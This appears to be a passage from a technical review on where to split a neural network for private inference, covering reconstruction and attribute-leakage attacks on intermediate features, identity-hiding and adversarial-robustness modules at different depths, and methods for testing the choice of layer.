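Hwang and colleagues derive a lower limit on the reconstruction error of any attacker, including one who knows the network and what typical photographs look like. An earlier limit used only the total Fisher information over all directions in the photograph. Suppose two directions have Fisher information 100 and 0.01, and the attacker knows nothing in advance. The earlier limit on the error is 2/(100 + 0.01), or about 0.02, which would suggest that the network exposes nearly everything. The new limit averages the inverses, (1/100 + 1/0.01)/2, and is about 50 because one of the directions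 is almost lost.

When the network adds no noise, the new limit depends only on directions that the network discards for every photograph. ReLU layers switch off different neurons for different photographs, so a layer might discard much of each photograph and still have a limit of zero. Discarding content also gives less protection if the content is easy to guess. For instance, an attacker who knows that skin tones vary smoothly can fill in many missing pixels.

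A copy with a large pixel error can still reveal what the picture shows, so Hwang and colleagues extend the limit to similarity measures that match human judgement better. These limits apply only to reconstruction, so a layer with a high limit could still reveal a person's gender.

### Recognizable pictures from late layers

In *What Your Features Reveal*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) recovered much clearer pictures from late layers than older attacks had. Those attacks recovered so little that late layers looked safe. Ren, He and colleagues used FIA-Flow, a method that turns features back into images with a pretrained image generator. The attacker in their experiments could not see the network's weights and had about 4,000 pairs of photographs and features to learn from.

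They tested it on 1,000 other ImageNet photographs. A ResNet-50 labelled each recovered picture, and they counted how often its label matched the original's. Random guessing would match about 0.1% of the time. They also used a vision-language model to describe the original and recovered pictures and judge whether both showed the same main object. The table gives the results for features from a ResNet-50, with pixel error converted from the paper's signal-to-noise ratios to a percentage of the brightness range.

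| Layer (of 50) | Pixel error | Correct label | Same main object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2% | 71.3% | 70.1% |
| 19 | 3.3% | 71.0% | 69.8% |
| 31 | 4.8% | 69.8% | 63.4% |
| 49 | 9.6% | 36.8% | 18.0% |

A middle layer offers almost no more protection against this attack than an early one. Moving the split point from a fifth of the way through the network to well past the middle reduced the share of correct labels by only 1.5 percentage points.

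How safe a late layer looks also depends on the attack. Three older methods produced pictures with the correct label 0%, 8.1% and 27.3% of the time at layer 49. The method that scored 8.1% scored 65.2% at layer 10, so an engineer who relied on it would have greatly overestimated how well depth protects the photograph.

The result at layer 49 is harder to interpret. A simpler version of FIA-Flow, without the generator's refinement, had almost the same pixel error there but only 4.4% correct labels. Running the refinement for ten steps instead of one made the pixels slightly less accurate but raised the share of matching objects from 18.0% to 38.3%. So the refinement seems to add plausible detail of the right kind without bringing the picture closer to the original. A late layer in a classifier has to contain the class, and a picture of any dog of the right breed would count as a success. For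 a smile detector, the equivalent might be a sharp, realistic photograph of a different person smiling.

That explanation works less well for DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. Its training didn't require it to represent ImageNet classes, yet pictures recovered from its last block had the correct label 42.8% of the time. The pixel error was again about 10%, so they too may show the right kind of object but not the particular one in the photograph.

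### Attributes that the task does not need

Song and Shmatikov trained a gender classifier that also learned to tell people apart, an effect they called "overlearning." The feature that revealed identity has 64 entries, computed from 7,500 pixel values. They didn't try to reconstruct faces from it, and a faithful copy from so few numbers seems unlikely.

They found the same effect in other kinds of data. In each case, they trained a probe with two hidden layers on the network's last hidden layer. Guessing means always giving the most common answer.

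| Network's task | Attribute | Guessing | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, from a face | Race | 42.52% | 62.18% |
| Indoors or outdoors, from a photograph | Type of scene | 1.37% | 31.03% |
| Mortality risk, from medical records | Age group | 16.00% | 32.52% |
| Author's age, from a tweet | Author | 6.93% | 38.46% |
| Score, from a review's text | Author | 15.88% | 33.09% |
| Identity, from a picture of a head | Whether two heads are from the same photograph | 68.50% | 87.95% |

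The scene figures probably count an answer as correct if it is among the probe's five best guesses. The dataset has 200 photographs in each of 365 categories, so one guess would be right by chance 0.27% of the time, and five guesses 1.37%. The identity figures may work the same way. A single guess could be right by chance 1.42% of the time only if one person appeared in more than 1,000 of the 74,000 pictures, and the average person appears in 148. The network leaks identity either way, but naming a person within five guesses a third of the time is less alarming than doing so in one.

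Song and Shmatikov also trained the gender classifier on faces of only one race, so it had no racial differences to learn from. A probe could still correctly predict the race of new faces 60.8% to 62.0% of the time, almost as often as before. Race is evidently readable from general features of faces, so it is hard to prevent this leakage by choosing different training photographs.

These accuracies come from the last hidden layer, but other experiments in the paper compare layers. The early layers of a gender classifier were very similar to those of networks trained to recognize race or identity. The identity network's late layers were similar too. Song and Shmatikov suggest that varied training data push a network towards general features. A gender classifier trained on 500 people moved further from its random starting point than one trained on 50, although both had the same number of pictures.

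They also took gender classifiers trained to hide identity only in the last layer, cut them after each of five layers, added new layers, and trained the result to identify people from a small set of examples. For one classifier, cutting after the first layer gave results 1.5 percentage points better than training a network from scratch, compared with 7.4 points for the third layer and 4.5 for the last. With two stronger settings for hiding identity, cutting after the third or fourth layer again worked best.

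The middle and later layers were the most useful for building a face recognizer, as one might expect from the transfer experiments. But the differences are small. Without any hiding, the gain on the same faces varied between 7 and 15 points with the amount of training data but showed no clear trend. The test measures how useful a layer's weights are to someone building a recognizer, not how much one user's feature reveals.

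*AttriBE* showed with body-recognition networks that information about other attributes can change differently across layers, so a layer that hides one personal attribute relatively well may hide another poorly.

### Nuisances in the upper layers

The case for later layers assumes that depth also removes irrelevant information. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested this with pictures in which shape, texture and colour varied independently. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to recognize one of these properties and used linear probes to read the other two from the upper layers. The irrelevant properties were harder to read than in an untrained network, but the probes still did better than chance (14.3%). In AlexNet, the irrelevant properties became steadily harder to read from the last convolutional layer onwards.

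The untrained AlexNet showed the same decline, and its random weights can't have learned what to discard, so the decline may not come from learning to remove nuisances. Another set of pictures showed large letters made up of small ones. In the untrained network, probe accuracy for both the large and the small letters was above 60% at the last convolutional layer (chance was 4.3%) and lower in the layers after it.

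The likely reason is that the later layers are narrower. AlexNet's convolutional part outputs 9,216 numbers, and Hermann and Lampinen had narrowed the next layers to 29 units for the shapes and 95 for the letters. Much of the apparent effect of depth could come from squeezing the feature into fewer numbers, which a network's designer could do at any depth. Hermann and Lampinen probed only the upper layers, so their results don't show how readable the properties were in earlier layers.

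They also made one irrelevant property match the relevant one in a chosen share of pictures. In a network trained to recognize shapes, colour was generally no easier to read than in an untrained network until that share reached 90%, when it became slightly easier. A moderate correlation with the label doesn't necessarily make an attribute more prominent, although it does set a minimum on how much the feature must reveal about that attribute.

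In another experiment, a small network received 32 on-off inputs. Half formed a feature that a linear layer could extract, and half formed one that required an XOR-type calculation. Even when a group of inputs was irrelevant to the label, a probe could recover a single input from that group about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But probes could reliably recover the XOR-type feature only when the network was using it, and nonlinear probes did little better.

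A modest loss of detail can make properties that depend on many exact details disappear, while simple irrelevant properties remain easy to read. If a probe reads each of two inputs correctly 80% of the time, and its errors are independent, the XOR of the two readings will be correct 68% of the time. With eight inputs, the figure falls to about 51%.

Some nuisances even become easier to read. In a 2016 study by Hong, Yamins, Majaj and DiCarlo, presented in lecture slides from Stanford, a network learned to recognize categories of objects. As it trained, estimates of an object's position from its features improved, although recognition was meant not to depend on position. The study found a similar pattern in monkeys, where an object's position and size were easier to read from a late visual area than from an earlier one. The pictures showed objects against unrelated, cluttered backgrounds.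 Finding an object's position requires separating it from the background, which is also a step towards recognizing it.

*The spatiotemporal neural dynamics of object location representations in the human brain* similarly reports that networks trained only to categorize objects develop representations of location in much the same way as the brain does. *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks* reports that orientation could be read at every stage of the macaque visual pathway, and that the top layers of deep networks also contained units that respond to it.

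Not every property follows this course. *Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* compared human brain scans with separate models of object shape and object category. From the first visual area to a late one, the match with shape fell from 18% to 10%, while the match with category rose from −6% to 40%. These figures measure how well patterns of brain activity fit each model, so they aren't comparable to probe accuracies.

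Brains may also be a poor guide to how artificial networks handle nuisance variables. *Limits to visual representational correspondence* reports that object representations became less invariant from lower to higher layers in 14 convolutional networks, but more invariant along the human visual pathway. A system can represent category invariantly and still carry position if it keeps the two in separate directions. Feature separation needs this arrangement, and depth alone doesn't seem to guarantee it.

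### What probes can establish

When a linear probe fails, the features may still encode the attribute in a nonlinear form, as in the XOR example. An earlier study used logistic regression, a linear method, to test features trained to hide sensitive attributes. Song and Shmatikov used a probe with hidden layers on features trained in the same way and recovered much more. Their result is also only a lower limit on what the features reveal, because an attacker with more data or a better classifier might recover more.

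A successful probe shows that someone who sees the feature can predict the attribute, but it doesn't show that the network uses the attribute. In Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, probes decoded colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, which wasn't using colour for any task. In the experiment with on-off inputs, probes could also decode the easy feature when it didn't predict the label at all.

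A server that receives a smile detector's features can read identity from them whether or not the detector uses identity, so that use makes no difference to privacy. But whether a network's decisions depend on race matters a great deal for fairness. Testing this requires changing the attribute, or the part of the feature that carries it, and checking whether the output changes. In a similar test, Hermann and Lampinen made one feature uninformative in the test data and measured how accurate the network remained.

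An average accuracy can also hide large differences between people. If a probe correctly identifies the person in a third of photographs, it might recognize everyone a third of the time, or always recognize a third of the people and never the rest. The probe could identify people with unusual faces every time, even at a layer where its average accuracy seems acceptable.

Comparing layers with probes can also mislead, because a probe on a wide layer receives more inputs than one on a narrow layer. Testing the same layers in an untrained copy of the network, as Hermann and Lampinen did, helps separate the effects of training from those of the architecture. For a privacy decision, however, only the probe's accuracy on the trained network matters, regardless of its cause.

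## Separating features at a chosen layer, and why it is often a middle one

A separation method changes what the chosen layer contains, so knowing how much information each layer of an ordinary network leaks isn't enough to choose where to separate features. The most direct evidence comes from running the same method at several depths, as Osia and colleagues did for hiding identity and two other groups did for resisting adversarial perturbations. The deepest position tested usually gave the best results. The best-supported reasons for stopping at a middle layer are practical, such as the extra computation needed to run more layers on a phone.

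### Hiding identity

Osia and colleagues start with a network that already predicts facial attributes and cut it at an intermediate layer. They then retrain it so that the feature *h* at the cut maximizes

*I*(*h*; *Y*) − *β* *I*(*h*; *S*),

where *Y* is the attribute to predict, *S* is the person's identity and *β* sets how much hiding identity matters. Unlike the information bottleneck, this penalizes only information about identity.

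Neither term is practical to compute, so they use bounds. The usual classification loss replaces the first term. For the second, they derive an approximate upper bound proportional to the average squared distance between the features of different people. After scaling each entry of the feature to a variance of 1, they minimize

classification loss + *λ* [Σ ‖*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ‖² + Σ (*c* − ‖*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ‖²)].

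The first sum is over pairs of photographs of different people, the second is over pairs of photographs of the same person, and *λ* and *c* are constants. Training therefore pulls different people's features together and pushes the same person's features apart, which is the opposite of how engineers train a face recognizer.

A narrow layer inserted at the cut reduces the feature to ten numbers. The network is retrained to predict the attributes, then trained further with the extra loss. When the system is in use, the phone also adds random noise to the ten numbers. More noise hides identity better but makes the attributes harder to predict, so varying the noise gives a range of trade-offs for each trained network.

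Privacy is measured by ranking everyone in the test set by how likely each is to be the person in the photograph. If the right person comes in position *r* among *n* people, the "log-rank privacy" is the average of log *r* / log *n*. With the 608 people in the test set, fifth place scores about 0.25. A random ranking scores about 0.85 on average, so a score well below 1 can still mean that no information about identity leaks.

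Without added noise, the retrained networks predicted the attributes with accuracy within 0.5% of the original's. With noise, the extra loss gave more privacy at the same accuracy. Osia and colleagues also reconstructed photographs from a late layer, conv7. The faces were recognizable when reconstructed from the original network's features but not from the retrained network's, which supports their warning that depth alone does not guarantee privacy.

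They compared four layers, and later ones gave the better trade-off. At 95% accuracy on gender, conv7 had 10% more log-rank privacy than conv4-2, the earliest of the four. It also took about 90% longer to run on a phone. Their measurements give the following shares of the cost of running the whole network:

| Split point | Share of running time | Share of memory |
|---|---|---|
| conv4-2 | 45% | 65% |
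| conv5-1 | 52% | 70% |
| conv6-1 | 65% | 79% |
| conv7 | 86% | 87% |

Measured by running time, the earliest layer tested is close to the middle of the network. The experiment therefore compares middle layers with late ones, and the late ones performed better.

Reducing every layer to ten numbers makes this comparison fairer, because a narrower layer hides more information at any depth. But a later cut also leaves more layers before it that training can adjust to remove identity, so some of conv7's advantage may come from this extra capacity rather than from what conv7 originally contained. Retraining the same number of layers before each cut would help separate the two explanations.

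The method also leaves some identity information in the feature. At 90% accuracy on gender, the right person was on average 30% of the way down the ranking, compared with 50% for a random order. Osia and colleagues give a probability of 0.88 that the right person falls below the top tenth, but the normal distribution they assume gives about 0.79 with their figures.

One of their tests could miss all the identity information in a feature. It identifies a person by finding the photograph with the nearest feature, but training has deliberately altered those distances. Suppose each feature is two numbers, with Ann's two photographs at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and Beth's at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The nearest neighbours of each photograph belong to the other woman, so the test always fails. Yet a classifier with a hidden layer could tell the two women apart, as in the XOR example. Osia and colleagues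 acknowledge that a high error rate on this test does not by itself establish privacy.

### Repairing unreliable activations

In *Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2023) separate features for a different purpose, to help networks recognize pictures that an attacker has altered by up to 8/255 of the brightness range per pixel. Earlier defences switched off the activations that the attack had disrupted most. Kim, Cho and colleagues argue that these activations still contain useful information, so they try to repair them instead.

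A small network reads the feature *f* at the chosen layer and gives each entry a score *m* between 0 and 1. The scores split the feature into a robust part and a non-robust part:

*f*⁺ = *m* ⊗ *f* and *f*⁻ = (1 − *m*) ⊗ *f*,

where ⊗ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. An activation of 2.0 with a score of 0.9, for example, contributes 1.8 to the robust part and 0.2 to the other.

To learn useful scores, the method trains an extra classifier on both parts with the loss

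−log *p*⁺(correct class) − log *p*⁻(most likely wrong class).

The probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ are the classifier's predictions from *f*⁺ and *f*⁻. The loss is low when the activations that support the right answer are in *f*⁺ and those that support the network's most likely mistake are in *f*⁻.

Another small network, *R*, then computes a correction:

*f*⁻(repaired) = *f*⁻ + (1 − *m*) ⊗ *R*(*f*⁻).

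It trains on a further loss, which is low when the extra classifier predicts the correct class from the repaired *f*⁻. The rest of the main network receives the sum of *f*⁺ and the repaired *f*⁻. All these components train together with the main network on attacked pictures.

For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the share of pictures on which the network withstood all four attacks in the main test rose from 45.51% to 48.34%. Accuracy under AutoAttack, a stronger standard collection of attacks, rose from 44.11% to 46.41%. Accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by more than either gain, from 85.02% to 81.46%, though it improved in some other combinations of network, dataset and training method.

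Separation accounts for only part of the gain. Repairing the whole feature without splitting it gave 47.60% in the main test, so splitting added about 0.7 of the 2.8 points. Discarding the non-robust part gave 47.32%. The non-robust part alone gave 33.11% before repair and 46.93% after it, so it evidently contains useful information. Some of that information may come from the robust activations, since a tenth of an activation that scores 0.9 still ends up in *f*⁻.

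### The same module at different depths

In the *Supplementary Materials* to the paper, Kim, Cho and colleagues inserted the module after each of a ResNet-18's four blocks of layers in turn. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison for their own module, A3, in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*. A3 multiplies each channel by 1 − *s*, where *s* lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the picture. During training, A3 also makes a copy multiplied by 1 + *s*, and the network is penalized when the reduced version predicts worse than the amplified one.

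The table gives the accuracy of both modules on CIFAR-10, in percent. The baselines differ slightly because each group trained its own networks.

| Position in ResNet-18 | Recalibration, unaltered | Recalibration, four attacks | A3, unaltered | A3, four attacks | A3, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No module | 85.02 | 45.51 | 85.04 | 46.05 | 44.28 |
| After block 1 | 84.58 | 44.89 | 85.27 | 48.58 | 47.02 |
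| After block 2 | 83.76 | 45.28 | 84.61 | 47.71 | 46.06 |
| After block 3 | 82.60 | 46.33 | 79.11 | 47.85 | 44.75 |
| After block 4 | 81.46 | 48.34 | 84.37 | 51.04 | 47.28 |
| After blocks 3 and 4 | 82.18 | 46.91 | 71.13 | 38.47 | 36.87 |

Recalibration resisted attacks better the later it was placed, although after block 1 or 2 it did slightly worse than no module. But accuracy on unaltered pictures fell with each later placement. A middle position would therefore be a poor choice for either purpose, since leaving the module out would be best for ordinary pictures and putting it at the end would be best against attacks.

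A3 also did best after block 4, but its results didn't improve steadily with depth. Under AutoAttack, block 1 was only 0.26 points behind block 4, and block 3 was the worst single position. In WideResNet-34-10, a larger network with only three blocks, the middle block did better than the last under AutoAttack (51.69% against 51.62%) but worse under the four attacks (53.02% against 53.82%). Differences this small could easily come from chance in training, so the middle and the end of that network are about equally good places for A3. Placing it after the first block reduced accuracy under AutoAttack to 42.55%, from 48.18% in the unmodified network.

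Using either module in two places gave worse results than using it only after block 4, so separating features at more depths is not necessarily safer.

Gonçalves and colleagues also retrained networks with the recalibration module and found a smaller benefit. Accuracy under the four attacks rose by 1.6 points on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.8 in the original paper. On CIFAR-100, with the larger network, it fell from 24.69% to 23.33%. Since the module's benefit varies this much between networks, its best position may well vary too.

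An earlier method also works at the end of the network. Kim, Lee and Ro (2022), in *Distilling Robust and Non-Robust Features in Adversarial Examples by Information Bottleneck*, add random noise to each channel of the last convolutional layer and measure how much each can tolerate before the prediction gets worse. They call the tolerant channels robust. On attacked CIFAR-10 pictures, a VGG-16 was right 44.71% of the time with all its channels and 99.38% with only the robust ones. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because the method selects the channels using each picture's correct label, which an engineer wouldn't have for a new picture.

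### Separating in several stages

AdverISF, the method of Ning and colleagues, has no particular attribute to hide. It splits each input into a task code and a noise code without any labels that mark which information is which. The loss for the task code is

*L*_task = prediction error + *β* × KL divergence.

The KL divergence measures how far the code's distribution for one input is from a fixed bell curve. It is zero if the code is the same random noise for every input, and it grows as the code carries more detail. The noise code has a similar loss with a much weaker penalty on detail.

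A third loss keeps the two codes independent. A small network called a discriminator receives pairs of codes, some from the same input and others shuffled between inputs, and learns to tell them apart. If both codes contained the lighting, for example, the codes in a genuine pair would agree about it and those in a shuffled pair often wouldn't. The encoders train to remove such clues. The whole objective is

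*L* = *L*_task + *L*_noise + *λ* *L*_adv,

where *L*_adv is low when the discriminator fails.

A second stage splits the noise code again to recover the useful signals in it. The final prediction uses the task codes from both stages. The second stage can recover only what the first noise code kept, so the penalty on detail in that code has to be weak.

AdverISF helps most when there is little training data. Ning and colleagues used it to predict the strength of concrete and scored the predictions by *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. With 30 training examples, AdverISF scored 0.526 and an ordinary information-bottleneck network scored 0.270. With 500 examples, AdverISF scored at most 0.829 and a plain network scored 0.886. Similarly, on CIFAR-10, AdverISF was ahead with 100 training images but behind a competing method with 1,000 (51.9% against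 54.2%).

In a practical test, AdverISF scored 0.897 at predicting the strength of new cement mixtures, and the best competitor scored 0.795. The test included only nine mixtures, so one or two of them could have changed these scores considerably.

Removing the second stage reduced performance more than removing any other component. This supports separating features twice, but it isn't evidence about the depth at which to separate them. Ning and colleagues call the stages "layers", although each is a complete module with its own encoders. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the encoder is a ResNet-18 without its final classification layer, so separation starts at the end of that network. They did not compare this with separation at earlier positions.

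The method also isn't designed for privacy. If a person's identity helps predict the label, training tends to put identity in the task code, which is the part an engineer would keep.

### Reasons for stopping in the middle

Features in early layers don't yet separate by meaning, which is one reason to avoid those layers. An edge detector responds to both the corner of a mouth and the pattern on the wallpaper, so removing its output affects both. Kim, Cho and colleagues explain their weak results after the first blocks this way, and their measurements fit the explanation but don't test it. Gonçalves and colleagues point out that early blocks also have fewer channels, which may limit what a module can do there. A3 still worked fairly well after block 1 of the ResNet-18. The argument about meaning supports choosing a later layer, but it doesn't explain why a middle layer would be better than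 one near the end.

The usual argument against late layers is that they have lost useful detail or tied it too closely to the label. Transfer experiments confirm this for some networks and new tasks. The comparisons of separation methods measured only the task the network was trained for, where late layers don't have this disadvantage. A middle layer may be better if the server has to handle new tasks later, but none of these comparisons tested separation for that purpose.

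The split may also need to leave enough later layers to make use of the cleaned feature. This is plausible when those layers are frozen, since Yosinski and colleagues found that neighbouring layers adapt to each other. But recalibration worked best after block 4 of a ResNet-18, where only an averaging step and one linear layer remain. The whole network was trained together with the module, so the last layer could adapt. The comparisons don't show whether a frozen server network would use the cleaned feature less effectively.

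Computing time is the most directly measured reason for choosing a middle layer. On the phone that Osia and colleagues tested, running the whole network took 2.2 times as long as stopping at conv4-2. A phone that can run the whole network could send only the answer, which reveals as little about identity as the task allows. Osia and colleagues recognize that this looks ideal, but they reject it because the network may be too large for the phone and the company may not want to hand over its whole model. The company's reluctance is an assumption, though a reasonable one.

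Bandwidth is a weaker reason to choose a middle layer. A middle layer may produce fewer numbers than the photograph contains, but a narrow layer inserted at the cut reduces the amount much further, and an engineer can insert one at any depth. An uncompressed colour image of 224 by 224 pixels takes about 150,000 bytes, while a narrow layer's output of ten numbers takes 40 bytes in the usual format.

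Width matters even more when privacy depends on added noise. *An Adaptive Technique for Neural Network Training with Private Features* (Monir, Fauzan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for protecting people in the training data whose labels are public but whose other details are private, such as users who post product ratings. The usual method adds noise to the gradients during training, but this one adds it to the output of one intermediate layer, called the sanitization layer. The paper treats that layer's position and width as design choices that affect accuracy.

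Their guarantee is differential privacy, which limits how much one person's record can change the probability of any result. A standard formula for the noise is

*σ* ≥ Δ √(2 ln(1.25/*δ*)) / *ε*,

where Δ is the most that one record can change the layer's output, and smaller values of *ε* and *δ* mean stronger privacy. If the layer has *k* entries and the method limits each to the range from −*C* to *C*, replacing a record can change the output by up to 2*C*√*k*. A layer with 400 entries therefore needs noise with twice the standard deviation that a layer with 100 needs. If a network's middle layers are wider than its late ones, this alone could make the late ones look better. A fair comparison of depths has to keep the width the same.

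Ren and colleagues' pictures of simple and complex components don't compare layers, so they don't give another reason to choose a middle one. A middle layer is often a sensible compromise, but more because of computing costs and future uses than because of noise.

### How priorities change the best layer

Even with perfect measurements, the choice depends on how much an engineer values privacy. Suppose a separation method gives the results below at three depths. The figures are invented. The task is to detect a smile, and the sensitive attribute has two equally common values, so guessing is right 50% of the time. The score is

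task accuracy − *w* × (attribute accuracy − 50),

where *w* is the number of points of task accuracy worth giving up to reduce attribute accuracy by one point.

| Layer | Task accuracy | Attribute accuracy | Score at *w* = 0.1 | Score at *w* = 0.5 | Score at *w* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 60% | 79.0 | 75.0 | 30.0 |
| Middle | 88% | 62% | 86.8 | 82.0 | 28.0 |
| Late | 90% | 75% | 87.5 | 77.5 | −35.0 |

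The late layer scores highest when privacy matters little, the middle layer when *w* is between about 0.15 and 4, and the early layer when privacy matters a great deal. The middle layer's wide range assumes that the attribute classifier is as good as a real attacker's. If a better classifier reached 70% at the middle layer and did no better at the others, the range would shrink to between 0.4 and 0.8.

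An engineer may find it easier to set a limit on attribute accuracy than to choose a weight. If accuracy must stay below 65%, the middle layer is the best choice, and if it must stay below 61%, only the early layer qualifies.

In the example, a middle layer is best because attribute accuracy jumps between the middle and late layers. But Osia and colleagues found that later layers gave more privacy at the same task accuracy. A layer that is at least as good on both privacy and task accuracy is the better choice at every positive *w*, and only the computation it requires could justify an earlier cut.

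### Testing the choice of depth

A sound way to choose a layer is to run the complete separation method at several depths, from early to late, and also measure what the network's answer reveals by itself. The feature should have the same width at every layer, and the method's settings need separate tuning at each one. Otherwise the comparison may favor the layer the method was originally designed for. Repeating the training from several random starting points shows whether a half-point difference could be due to chance.

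The next step is to freeze the trained network and train new classifiers to predict the sensitive attribute from the separated features. The attackers from the original training are a poor test because the network has learned to defeat them.

Classifiers that weren't trained on the separated features can be even more misleading. In *Variational Feature Compression for Model-Specific Representations*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compress the output of a ResNet-18 and turn it into an image that only one chosen classifier is supposed to classify correctly. On CIFAR-100, that classifier was right up to 72.23% of the time, while three others were right less than 2% of the time, close to the 1% expected from guessing. The image must still contain information about the class, since the chosen classifier could identify it. The others failed because the image was in an unfamiliar form. A new classifier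 trained on such images could presumably identify the class too, a possibility that Guo and colleagues leave to future work.

Wang, Huang and Yang (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving End-to-End Spoken Language Understanding*, use a stronger test. Their system works out what a spoken command asks for while hiding the exact words and the speaker. It divides one hidden layer into four parts of 64 numbers each, for the command's intent, the words, the speaker and information that all three tasks share. After training the system, they freeze its encoder and train new attackers from random weights on speech from other datasets. They report that their method reduces attackers' success almost to the level of guessing.

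As described, the attackers read only the part reserved for the intent, although the intent classifier in the four-part design also uses the shared part. If a device sends both parts to the server, the attackers in the test should receive both.

It is worth trying several kinds of attacker, including ones with hidden layers, and reporting the most successful. If an attacker's accuracy is still rising with more labelled examples, the measured leakage is too low. When the attribute is identity, the attacker's training and test photographs should show the same people but come from different occasions. Otherwise the attacker may recognize the room or the clothes instead of the person.

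The engineer then picks a layer and tests it on data from another source, such as photographs from a different camera or collection. Task accuracy may fall because the method removed information that the task needs on the new photographs. Attribute accuracy may rise because training removed only the signs of identity that were common in the training photographs. The attackers should also train on examples from the new source, since a real attacker could collect them. The engineer can then repeat the comparison of layers on the new data, without changing the original choice, to see whether the same depth is still best.
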